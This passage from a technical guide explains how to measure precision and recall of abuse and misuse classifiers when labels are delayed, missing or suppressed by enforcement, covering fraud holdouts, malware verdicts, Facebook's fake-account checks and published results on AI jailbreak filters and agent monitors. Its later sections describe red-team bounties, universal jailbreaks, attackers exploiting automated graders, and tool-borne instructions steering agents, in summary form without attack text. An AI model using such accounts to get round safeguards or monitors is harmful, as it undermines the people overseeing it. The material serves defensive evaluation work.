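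Real delays may not follow an exponential distribution. Chargebacks, for example, probably cluster after monthly statements arrive. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) presents a model that assumes no particular shape for the delay distribution and predicted purchases better than an exponential model on a real dataset. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) sorts delays into one-day bins, with a final bin for delays longer than a chosen limit.

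A flexible delay distribution doesn't help much if all the flags are recent. Suppose 20% of the AI service's flags were abusive and confirmation took 17 days on average, instead of 30% and 30 days. In both cases, the operator would have confirmed about 11% of its flags by day 14. At day 7, the expected numbers of confirmed flags would be 135 and 125, a difference that could easily be chance. The two cases would become distinguishable only later, with 20% and 28.5% of flags confirmed by day 90.

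None of these corrections can account for labels that never arrive, because they estimate delays only from labels that did arrive. If a quarter of missed abuse is never reported, the operator will know of 118 missed exchanges at day 30. Dividing by 39% gives an estimate of 300 missed exchanges instead of the true 400, so the operator gets the wrong recall of 67% at day 30 instead of after a year. A delayed-feedback model also counts unreported abuse as benign.

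Cases that are labeled late may also be harder to detect. In *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023), even a model trained without any label delay did somewhat worse on purchases that took longer to arrive. If the same is true of abuse, early recall figures will be too high.

Another option is to count each pending case as a fraction of an abusive one, using the classifier's calibrated probability of abuse, instead of drawing random labels as multiple imputation does. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* tried this on 284,807 real card transactions with simulated delays, where only a tenth of the flagged transactions ever got labels. Measured recall was about 42 points too low without the correction. With the correction, the error was 1 point when labels arrived immediately and 14 points when they were late.

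An operator can avoid modelling the delays by having reviewers investigate a random sample of pending cases immediately. If they investigated 200 of the 1,776 flags pending at day 14, they would find about 42 abusive ones, which would put precision at 30% with a standard error of about 2.5 points. This also counts abuse that would otherwise never be confirmed, if the reviewers can recognise it. Gaikwad proves a similar result for training, where each randomly chosen case labelled early adds about one case to the effective sample size.

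### Is it delay or a change in tactics?

A fall in measured precision may mean that abusers have found a way around the classifier, or only that investigators have a backlog. Suppose the AI service's 14-day precision drops from its usual 11% to 8%. New tactics could have cut true precision to 21.5%, or the average delay could have risen from 30 days to 45:

| Age of flags | Usual | New tactics, same delay | Same precision, longer delay |
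|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| 30 days | 19% | 14% | 15% |
| 90 days | 29% | 20% | 26% |
| Eventually | 30% | 21.5% | 30% |

The two explanations give the same figure at day 14, and 2,000 flags are too few to tell them apart reliably at day 30. The difference is clear by day 90, but abusers will have had three months to exploit any weakness. Both explanations can also be true at once, since investigators may need longer to recognise an unfamiliar scheme. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that regulated institutions must test and validate software before they deploy it, so a bank takes even longer to respond.

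An operator can't safely assume that label delay explains every fall in measured performance, because real declines can be large. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, tested models on apps from the training period and from later years. One model's recall was 98% for the training period, 49% for the years soon after it and 36% for the most distant years, with wide variation from year to year.

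A change in the prevalence of abuse is a third possible cause, since precision falls when abuse becomes rarer. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* suggests monitoring recall and specificity, which don't depend on prevalence, and splitting each change in F1 into a part due to prevalence and a part due to the classifier. In one set of simulations, this method correctly identified the cause of 93% of the alarms due to prevalence and 86% of those due to a real change in performance. But all the labels in that test arrived at once, and the method tends to attribute alarms caused by random noise to the classifier.

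During the card-fraud attack on Grab, a dashboard showing running precision would have been misleading. The police list stopped growing partway through, so measured precision would have fallen as the attack continued. By the end, He and Loh had about 1,350 flagged users and 140 confirmed fraudsters. They also found that the flags dropped to zero when the attack ended. If 83% of the flags had been false alarms about ordinary customers, they should have continued. This check needs no labels, but it assumes that ordinary customers' behaviour at those merchants did not change along with the attack.

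### Malware verdicts that keep changing

Unlike the labels discussed so far, which arrive once and stay the same, antivirus verdicts can change repeatedly because vendors keep updating their products. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues took 14,423 new files and had VirusTotal scan them every day for over a year. After day 50, more than 90% of the files still got a changed verdict from at least one of the 65 products. Over half of all the changes were glitches that reversed almost immediately. *Maat* (2020) found that almost 85% of the Android apps in one dataset had at least one changed verdict between two dates.

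A maturity window doesn't work well for single products, since the labels from many of them never settle. Combining products' labels helps more. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 42% of files were labelled both malicious and benign at some point during the year when one detection was enough to call a file malicious, but only 3% were when two detections were required. Stable labels aren't necessarily correct, though, since one of the five most stable products called every file benign.

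Researchers have often ignored changes in verdicts over time. Of 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 used verdicts from a single moment. Those that waited did so for periods ranging from ten days to more than two years. For their 2024 malware dataset, Joyce and colleagues collected verdicts within a day of each file's first appearance and again at least 90 days later, and used the later verdicts as labels.

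### Splitting data by when labels arrived

Delay also affects how evaluators should separate training data from test data. Malware researchers have long warned against training a classifier on files newer than the ones it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (2024) examined 259,230 Android apps from a five-year period, found biases in earlier studies, and provided tools for more realistic comparisons. But sorting cases by date isn't enough if the training labels weren't yet available when the classifier would have been trained.

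Suppose a bank trains a classifier on 1 June, using payments up to the end of May. In July, a cardholder disputes a payment made on 20 May. If a researcher repeats the experiment in December with the latest labels, that payment will be labelled as fraud in the training data, although the bank could not have known this on 1 June. The classifier will probably look better than it would have been in use. The researcher should train on the labels that were available on 1 June, but test on the most mature labels.

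*Back to the Future* applies this rule, which it calls temporal label consistency, to malware. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, its detector found 72% of malicious files, or 89% when experts labelled 80 files a day. It also detected 42% of the malicious files that all 32 antivirus products in the study had missed at first. If the test had used first-day labels, those detections would have counted as false positives.

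Joyce and colleagues' dataset separates training and test files by time, but some of its training labels rely on scans made during or after the test period. They train on the first 52 weeks of files and test on the next 12, and they count a file as benign only if a scan at least 30 days after it appeared was clean. For files from the last month of training, that scan took place after the test period had begun. A classifier deployed at the end of week 52 would have had to learn from worse labels.

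### What slow labels cost

Late labels can also make the classifier worse by delaying its updates. Botacin and Gomes (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, simulated this with Android malware that arrived in 250 rounds of 500 files. A drift detector compared the classifier's predictions with the true labels as they arrived, and triggered retraining when the errors changed. The researchers measured users' exposure by counting each malicious file once for every round it went undetected.

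Exposure rose by 50% when labels arrived 61 or 81 rounds late, depending on the drift detector. With longer delays, retraining stopped helping. In another experiment, a laboratory could analyse only a limited number of files per round, and the rest had to wait. Exposure was 4% higher than with unlimited capacity when the laboratory could analyse 300 files per round, and up to 75% higher when it could analyse only 10, which the researchers describe as a greater opportunity for attack.

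That 75% is mostly the effect of missing labels rather than late ones. A laboratory that analyses only 10 of every 500 files leaves 98% of them unlabelled at the end. Exposure was also 73% higher when the laboratory could analyse every file but received only those on which the classifier was least confident.

Botacin and Gomes also tried provisional labels from a second classifier. When the laboratory could analyse only 10 files per round and every file joined the queue, the provisional labels reduced the extra exposure from 72% to 43%. When it could analyse all 500, they raised exposure by 11%, presumably because some were wrong. The simulation used one dataset and one type of classifier. Its rounds have no fixed length, so it can't show how much harm a delay of, say, 19 days would do. According to earlier research that Botacin and Gomes cite, half of antivirus products take roughly that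 long to respond.

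## How can a classifier be evaluated when acting on its flags changes the outcome?

Waiting longer for labels does not help if the operator's action prevents them. When a payment company blocks a payment, the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the company never learns whether a chargeback would have followed. Similarly, when an AI service refuses a request, its operator never finds out what the user would have done with the answer.

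*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. The known outcomes therefore come from people whom judges considered fairly safe to release.

Suppose a payment company has the same illustrative figures as the AI service: 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and 2,000 flags, of which 600 are correct. If the company blocks every flagged payment, only the 400 missed frauds lead to chargebacks. An evaluator who treated chargebacks as a complete list of fraud would measure precision and recall at 0%, when they are actually 30% and 60%. This is the opposite of the error in recall that comes from reviewing only flagged cases, which makes it look too high.

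Blocking also spoils the data for the next classifier. Michael Manapat describes this at Stripe, an online payments company, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A fraud model trained on 2013 data did well in validation, and Stripe began to block payments that scored above 50. A year later the team repeated the procedure with the same features and algorithm, and the new model was much worse. Its training data came from a period when the old model was already blocking fraud, so the frauds the old model had stopped were missing. Manapat says that fraudsters also adapt, but that this did not explain such a large drop. *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, David Freeman's talk about fighting abuse at Facebook, lists keeping models from "forgetting the past" among the practical problems.

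Weighting the labelled cases can't fix this on its own, because it requires every case to have some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable. For example, some defendants are ineligible for bail, so courts never see what they would have done if released. A classifier that blocks every payment that scores above a threshold is a more extreme case, since no flagged payment can get a label.

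One proposal is to accept the experts' decision as the true label wherever experts almost always decide the same way. This can help train a model, but an operator can't use it to measure precision, because it assumes those flags are correct.

Labels that are missing not at random make evaluation even harder. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where some patients' outcomes stay unknown because of how doctors treated them. It warns that the usual corrections are hard to justify when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the same judgement the model is meant to support, and perhaps on unrecorded bedside factors.

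### When the content can still be judged

Some flags can still be labelled after the operator acts on them. If a social network removes a threatening post, reviewers can read it and decide whether it broke the rules. The network loses any reports that other users would have made, but it can measure precision by having staff review a random sample of removed posts.

A blocked payment is different, because its record looks much the same whether the buyer was the cardholder or a thief.

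Refusing a request to an AI model can hide evidence of what the user intended. Reviewers can usually tell whether a refused request asked for working malware. But a question about how to find someone's address may come from a stalker or an old friend, and the refusal may prevent a next message that might have made that clear. An operator can measure the share of refused requests that broke its policy, but that may be very different from the share that would have led to harm.

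### Learning from the most lenient reviewer

When people make the decisions, some let through cases that others would block. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing what would have happened in the blocked cases.

Suppose payment reviewers each handle 1,000 similar payments. The most lenient one approves 900, of which 120 turn out to be fraudulent. A stricter colleague approves 700, of which 70 are fraudulent. To compare the classifier with the stricter reviewer, the evaluator

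1. takes the 900 payments that the lenient reviewer approved, whose outcomes are all known;
2. ranks them by the classifier's score and removes the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700 approvals, as many as the stricter reviewer made;
3. counts the frauds among those 700 and divides by the full caseload of 1,000.

If 45 frauds remain, the classifier lets through frauds equal to 4.5% of the caseload, while the stricter reviewer lets through 7%. Both approve the same number of payments, so the classifier seems better at choosing which ones to approve.

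Contraction requires the reviewers' caseloads to be comparable, ideally because the operator assigned cases at random. It also requires a lenient reviewer, because it cannot test a policy that approves more cases than that reviewer did. In this example, it could not estimate what would happen if the classifier approved 950 payments. That reviewer also needs a large caseload, or the count of remaining frauds will depend mostly on chance.

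The result also assumes that the classifier would have blocked the 100 payments that the lenient reviewer blocked. If it would have approved some of them, contraction wrongly credits it with stopping any frauds among those. The method does not give precision or recall either, because anywhere from none to all of the 100 payments could be fraudulent. The classifier's recall on this caseload could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 80%, and its precision from 25% to 58%.

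*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which means assuming that the assignment affects who gets approved but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. In an abuse team, this assumption would fail if stricter reviewers also sent warnings that changed how users behaved after approval.

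Abuse teams seldom meet the conditions for contraction. Many route cases by language, type of abuse or reviewer seniority, so an expert on organised fraud gets harder cases than a new recruit. An evaluator could compare reviewers within one queue if that queue assigns cases at random. But software makes many blocking decisions on its own, and a single threshold provides no more lenient decisions for comparison. Different shops may set different thresholds, but their customers also differ, which confounds the comparison. Contraction is therefore most useful for manual review queues, and an operator that blocks automatically has to let through some cases it would otherwise block.

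### Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, the operator runs a new classifier on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The classifier therefore doesn't affect which chargebacks and complaints arrive, and the evaluator later compares them with the recorded flags.

A shadow test works best when nothing else is blocking the same cases. If an old classifier is already blocking the cases it flags, the test shows outcomes only for the rest. Suppose a new classifier flags 2,000 payments, 1,000 of which the old one blocked. If 250 of the other 1,000 lead to chargebacks, the new classifier's precision could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%, depending on how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent.

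Shadow deployment does no more harm than the existing system, but the operator forgoes the new classifier's benefit during the test, which in this example is the chance to stop 250 frauds. Offenders also have nothing to react to yet, so the results measure the classifier's performance before anyone tries to evade it.

### Letting a random share through

A holdout from enforcement is a random share of flagged cases that the operator allows. If the payment company lets through 5% of its 2,000 flags, about 100 payments proceed and about 30 lead to chargebacks. Estimated precision is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Because the holdout is one-twentieth of the flags, the company multiplies the 30 frauds by 20 and estimates that the classifier flagged 600 frauds in total. With the 400 known misses, that makes 1,000 frauds, so estimated recall is 60%.

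The chance of going through can also vary from case to case. Let πᵢ be that chance for payment i, which is 1 if the classifier did not flag it, and let yᵢ = 1 if the payment is fraudulent. Then

precision = Σ_flagged (yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ_flagged (1 / πᵢ)

recall = Σ_flagged (yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ_all (yᵢ / πᵢ)

where both kinds of sum include only payments that went through. These are the weights of importance sampling, applied to enforcement instead of review. Manapat gives a small example with four such payments:

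| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

With a threshold of 50, the flagged payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All the fraud has a weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. On the same four payments, a threshold of 62 would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%. A threshold of 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. An operator can test any number of thresholds or new classifiers on one holdout this way, without launching them.

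Stripe let through a smaller share of payments as the score rose, because those with very high scores were almost certainly fraud. This saves money and can give a more precise estimate for the same cost. If the only cost is the fraud let through, the estimate of the number of caught frauds is most precise for a given cost when πᵢ, the chance of letting payment i through, is proportional to √(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that the payment is fraudulent. A payment that is 99% likely to be fraud should then be let through about a seventh as often as one that is 50% likely.

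A much steeper curve produces the same very large weights that can distort an audit. When Stripe first charted its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the lines jumped whenever a payment with a weight as high as 10,000 entered or left the window.

The operator must also choose what to randomise. Fraudsters often try the same card several times. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of being allowed, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting through at least once. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which these would not be. Manapat's remedy is to allow or block a whole payment session together.

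Every holdout lets some harm through. In the example, it allows 30 frauds, although it also lets 70 genuine customers make their purchases. Doubling the holdout to 10% would double the number of frauds allowed but reduce the standard error of precision only from 4.5 points to about 3. Manapat suggests treating this fraud as a budget, such as $10,000 a month that the company deliberately allows.

That reasoning works for card fraud because the company can estimate the loss and repay the victim. It doesn't work for requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon or the sexual abuse of a child, because nobody can compensate for those harms and the people at risk have not agreed to the experiment. The operator would also learn too little from a holdout to estimate anything. If the AI service received 5 such requests in every 1,000,000 exchanges, a 5% holdout would let through an average of one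 per 4,000,000 exchanges. For the gravest misuse, the operator should block every flagged exchange and have qualified staff judge the content.

### Checks that genuine users can pass

An operator can ask a flagged user for proof of identity, a phone confirmation or a scan of the payment card instead of blocking them. This is reversible, since a genuine user who passes can carry on, and what the user does next may supply a label.

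*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) tested Daredevil, which checks payment cards through a phone's camera. Over three months, an app flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious and sent them to Daredevil, which passed 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Only 12 of the passed payments led to chargebacks. If victims reported all the fraud among the passed payments, at most about 39% of the app's flags were right, since some of the blocked payments may have been legitimate.

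The study gives Daredevil's false-negative rate as 0.16%, but that figure is the share of passed payments that were fraudulent (12 of 7,612). The false-negative rate is the share of fraudulent payments that passed, so it also depends on how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were fraudulent. It would be 0.25% if all of them were, and 11% if only 100 were. The live test can't be used to calculate the rate because the app did not share data on genuine customers whom Daredevil blocked.

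Treating a failed challenge as proof of abuse is also risky, because some benign users give up and some abusive users learn to pass. Suppose the AI service challenges all 2,000 flagged users, of whom 30% are abusive. If 90% of the benign users and 20% of the abusive ones pass, 620 users fail, and the estimated precision is 31%, close to the true 30%. If abusive users learn to pass 60% of the time, only 380 users fail, and the estimate drops to 19% even though the classifier's flags are the same.

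### How Facebook tested its fake-account checks

Facebook sends suspected fake accounts through a series of such challenges. In *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues studied whether a new challenge stopped more fake accounts and let more real users back in. They did not try to measure the precision or recall of the detector that flagged the accounts.

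The share of accounts that pass is a poor guide. Imagine that Facebook randomly assigns 10,000 flagged accounts to each of two challenges:

| | Old challenge | New challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Real accounts that pass | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Fake accounts that pass | 1,000 | 700 |
| Share of all accounts that pass | 40% | 40% |

The new challenge lets more real accounts through and stops more fake ones, but the overall pass rate is the same. Accounts are randomly assigned to the old or new challenge, so the two groups start with about the same number of real accounts, and the evaluator can see the improvement without knowing that number. The evaluator only has to label the accounts that pass, which helps because accounts that fail leave no further behaviour to judge.

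Labelling even those accounts took specialists a lot of work, because they needed about 400 labels per group to estimate each share to within five percentage points. With several checks per experiment and several experiments a week, they needed tens of thousands of labels a week. Facebook already had automatic rules for spotting bots, which were right 86% of the time but found only 6% of the abusive accounts that had passed.

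Kozlov and colleagues instead waited for a set period after each account passed, then used a decision tree to sort it as probably abusive, probably benign or still too empty to judge. The tree used signals such as the number of friends, time spent on the News Feed and reports from other users. They compared several versions with specialists' labels, which they treated as the truth:

| Version | Date | Abusive: precision, recall | Benign: precision, recall |
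|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | March 2018 | 65%, 61% | 76%, 78% |
| First tree | June 2018 | 74%, 32% | 25%, 82% |
| Second tree | July 2018 | 66%, 80% | 53%, 64% |
| Second tree | September 2018 | 42%, 70% | 57%, 62% |
| Faster tree | July 2018 | 61%, 76% | 59%, 36% |
| Many trees, retrained daily | November 2018 | 73%, 61% | 71%, 71% |
| Many trees, retrained daily | May 2019 | 68%, 62% | 61%, 61% |

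The first tree failed within three months because one important signal stopped distinguishing fake accounts from real ones. It was also flawed for experiments because one of its signals was whether the account had a mobile number, which users needed for the text-message challenge. Any experiment that offered this challenge more often would have changed the labels without changing who passed.

Labels this rough can still show which challenge is better if their error rates are the same in both groups. Suppose the model marks 60% of abusive accounts and 11% of others as abusive. If a new challenge reduces the true share of abusive accounts from 33% to 23% among those that pass, the measured share falls from 27% to 22%. The measurement correctly shows an improvement, but one only about half as large as the true one.

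Between July 2018 and May 2019, Facebook ran more than 120 experiments with 20,000 human labels and estimated that it had avoided another 50,000, about 70% of the labels it would otherwise have needed. Staff used the model to drop failing experiments early and checked promising ones with human labels before launch. The study also reports an 81% cut in waiting time, but only for the faster tree, which recognised just 36% of benign accounts. The version in regular use took as long as human labelling.

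Facebook also ran backtests, in which a small share of users kept the old challenge after the new one launched. These revealed three cases in which offenders had adapted to a new feature, which allowed staff to respond. The model automated this monitoring, although its daily retraining still needed recent human labels.

### Why measurement and enforcement need separate signals

Kozlov and colleagues never used their model to remove accounts, so offenders had no direct way to learn which signals it relied on. This follows the principle that David Freeman, who also worked on the study, describes in *The Abuse Uncertainty Principle* (2020). Under this principle, an operator can use a metric for measurement or for detection, but not for both.

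Freeman presents the principle as a corollary of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. One of the talk's examples is rate limiting, or capping how much an account can do in a given time. Suppose an operator estimates spam by counting accounts that send over 100 messages an hour, then starts to block those accounts. If a spammer who used to send 1,000 messages an hour from one account switches to sending 99 from each of eleven, the count falls to zero even though the spam has risen to 1,089 messages an hour.

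The count would be misleading even if spammers did not adapt. Once the operator blocks every account above the limit, the count falls to zero, no matter how much spam the accounts below it send.

For spam detection at Facebook, Freeman's team split its signals into two classes, one for enforcement and one for measurement, so that enforcement would not make the measurement signals less reliable. An operator could, for example, block accounts based on message rates and shared links, and measure the remaining spam through human review of a random sample. The drawback is that a signal reserved for measurement could have stopped some abuse.

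Separation also doesn't guarantee that a measure will last. The first Facebook tree lost an important signal through changes unrelated to the experiments, and Freeman says that measurement is never finished. Requiring separation seems too strict for signals that offenders can't easily control. A thief can't stop a cardholder from disputing a payment, so chargebacks from a random holdout remain useful for measurement even if the company also trains its classifier on them.

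### When a successful launch looks like a failure

Offenders' reactions can lower measured precision even when a classifier is doing what the operator wanted. Suppose the AI service starts to block its flags, which stops 600 abusive exchanges. Half of the abuse that it used to catch then disappears from the flags, either because those users give up or because they learn to evade the classifier:

| | At launch | Half give up | Half learn to evade |
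|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive exchanges flagged | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Benign exchanges flagged | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Abusive exchanges missed | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| Precision | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Recall | 60% | 43% | 30% |

Precision falls to 18% in both cases, and the flags alone can't show which occurred. If users gave up, total abuse fell from 1,000 exchanges to 700, and the classifier helped even though its precision and recall both fell. If they learned to evade it, unflagged abuse rose from 400 exchanges to 700. An audit of the unflagged pool would distinguish the two cases if it were large enough and reviewers could recognise the disguised requests.

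Retraining a classifier only on the cases it lets through can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a setting where people change their behaviour in response to a model and the operator sees outcomes only for those the model accepts. It shows that learning from the accepted cases alone can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the stable one, which is the model that would still be the best choice after people had reacted to it. This is a mathematical example, so it doesn't show how often the problem is that severe in practice.

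A backtest, in which one group of accounts keeps the old challenge after a new one launches, can help separate adaptation from other changes in traffic. If more fake accounts pass the new challenge than at launch, while the number passing the old one stays the same, offenders have probably learned to beat the new challenge. If both numbers rise, the cause may be a new wave of attacks. But a backtest can't show what would have happened without the launch, because offenders who face the new challenge on most of their accounts may also abandon the accounts that still get the old one.

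## What do published figures on misuse classifiers measure?

Most figures that AI companies and social platforms publish about their misuse classifiers are flag rates, results on test sets, or estimates of how much abuse reached users. Few are precision or recall on real traffic. To interpret a figure, a reader needs to know which cases it covers and who decided which of them were abusive.

### Anthropic's filters for weapons requests

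Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a system with one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a cheaper successor that judges each answer together with the request. These are the main figures from the two papers:

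| Figure | Pool | Reference label | Missing quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% more refusals (2025) | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | None | Precision and recall |
| 0.05% flagged (2026) | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | Precision and recall |
| 1.50% and 26.05% false positives (2025) | Two sets of chemistry test questions | All assumed benign | False-positive rate on ordinary traffic |
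| 95% of attacks refused (2025) | 5,681 attempts built for the test | All harmful by design; AI graders judged the answers | Recall on real misuse |
| 1 serious vulnerability (2026) | About 198,000 attempts by paid attackers | AI graders judged the answers | Recall on real misuse |

The 0.38% is about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025. Neither team reports how many of these flags were correct.

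Precision equals prevalence times recall, divided by the flag rate. A flag rate of 0.05% therefore fits very different classifiers:

| Prevalence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.20% | 20% | 80% |

The second and fourth classifiers have the same flag rate and precision, but one misses a fifth of the abuse and the other misses four-fifths.

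A flag rate does limit what a classifier's false-positive rate and recall can be. If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic and abuse is rare, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, even if every flag is wrong. Its recall can't exceed the flag rate divided by the prevalence, so at the invented AI service, where 0.1% of exchanges are abusive, it would catch at most half of the abuse. Precision would be the easiest missing figure to supply, because reviewers could estimate it to within about five percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen flagged exchanges.

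Cunningham and colleagues describe a refusal rate of 0.05% as substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of queries, while the second is a share of conversations and counts only refusals beyond those the model already made on its own. Their comparison table gives a production refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the older design. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about a third, compared with almost nine-tenths if 0.38% is the starting point.

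The same table lists two intermediate versions with even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. Lower rates count as better in this table, so a classifier that flagged nothing would get the best score. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the rise from 0.036% to 0.050% came from catching more misuse or from blocking more innocent users.

### False positives on chosen questions

The two chemistry figures are false-positive rates if the test questions are harmless. The 2025 classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives.

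Neither rate applies to ordinary traffic, which contains little chemistry. If 1,000 of the AI service's 1,000,000 exchanges resembled the GPQA questions, the classifier would wrongly block about 260 of them. That is 0.026% of all traffic, but the classifier would block about a quarter of a research chemist's questions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. These conversations are closer to what users ask, but their labels are weaker. An AI model selected conversations that it judged to be asking for chemistry information, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they were harmless, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

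### What red-team results measure

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours of red-teaming, nobody had found one that got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

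That early version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a later version that followed different rules and covered only chemical weapons. No single system was shown to achieve both the red-team result and the 0.38% figure.

Sharma and colleagues did test the later version on automated attacks, and it refused 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The 95% is recall on known positives, but these came from only ten dangerous questions and included only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. Real misuse probably includes plain requests that are easier to catch, and perhaps disguised ones that are harder to catch, so recall in production could be higher or lower than 95%.

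For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attempts include many failed variations on the same ideas, and one person who finds a working method can use it for any number of requests, so this result does not show that the classifier catches 99.9995% of misuse.

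The rate is more useful for comparing systems, though the counts are small. The older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand, compared with 0.005 per thousand for the new one. If the two were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would occur about 15% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, and the bounties and questions changed between rounds, so the evidence suggests that the new system is stronger but doesn't firmly establish it.

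Results also depend on who attacks the classifiers and how accurately the attacks are graded. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in one of the intermediate versions, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful attackers in 2025 had mostly exploited the automatic grading rather than the classifiers, so some attacks counted as successes probably gave little dangerous help.

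### Two tests of detectors in 2026

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines whether jailbreak detectors perform as well in use as their headline scores suggest. It tests four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four models and twelve families of attack.

A false-positive rate measured on one set of benign prompts can be too high or too low for another. In one study, each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions. On prompts from real users, one of the detectors flagged between 12% and 27% of benign prompts, depending on the model, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but these refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

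When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, the false-positive rates came close to the target, but the detectors missed nearly all attacks of some kinds. One detector had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.92 for a family of attacks, yet caught only 0.2% of them at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. For the same family on another model, recall rose from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The AUC doesn't show such jumps because it averages over all thresholds.

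At a stricter target of 1% false positives, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Even that setting would be unworkable at the AI service, because it would produce about 10,000 false flags for 416 correct ones, a precision of 4%.

The averages give each attack family equal weight, but real attackers use some families more than others. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks from one family and 5% from another. Its average is 50%, but its recall in production would be 86% if nine in ten attacks came from the first family, and 14% if nine in ten came from the second. An operator can't estimate recall in production from the average without knowing how often attackers use each family.

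Improving detection of one attack family can worsen detection of others. Some detectors compare each prompt with a bank of known harmful and benign examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of one such detector's 800 harmful examples with examples of an attack it had missed. On one model, the detector's catch rate for that attack family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, the same change did not improve detection of the targeted family and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%.

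The benign labels for WildChat came from software, so a detector that caught misuse the software missed would be scored as making a false positive. A positive label means that the prompt was an attack, not that it would have caused harm. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated test had counted as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of giving usable help. The attackers also did not adapt to the detectors, though real attackers probably would.

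*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also measures whether a monitor flags misuse in time. It uses about 6,200 artificial records of AI agents at work. In some, the harmful goal comes from the user, and in others it comes from text that reaches the agent through a tool. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal.

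One monitor flagged 94% of the records in which the user had a harmful goal, but it flagged only 43% within the interval. Most of the other flags came before the interval. Counting only flags within the interval seems rather strict, since an early flag can still prevent harm. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

The benchmark reports recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10% rather than the F1 score, because F1 depends on how common misuse is and the benchmark contains far more misuse than real traffic. This makes monitors easier to compare but gives little information about their precision in use.

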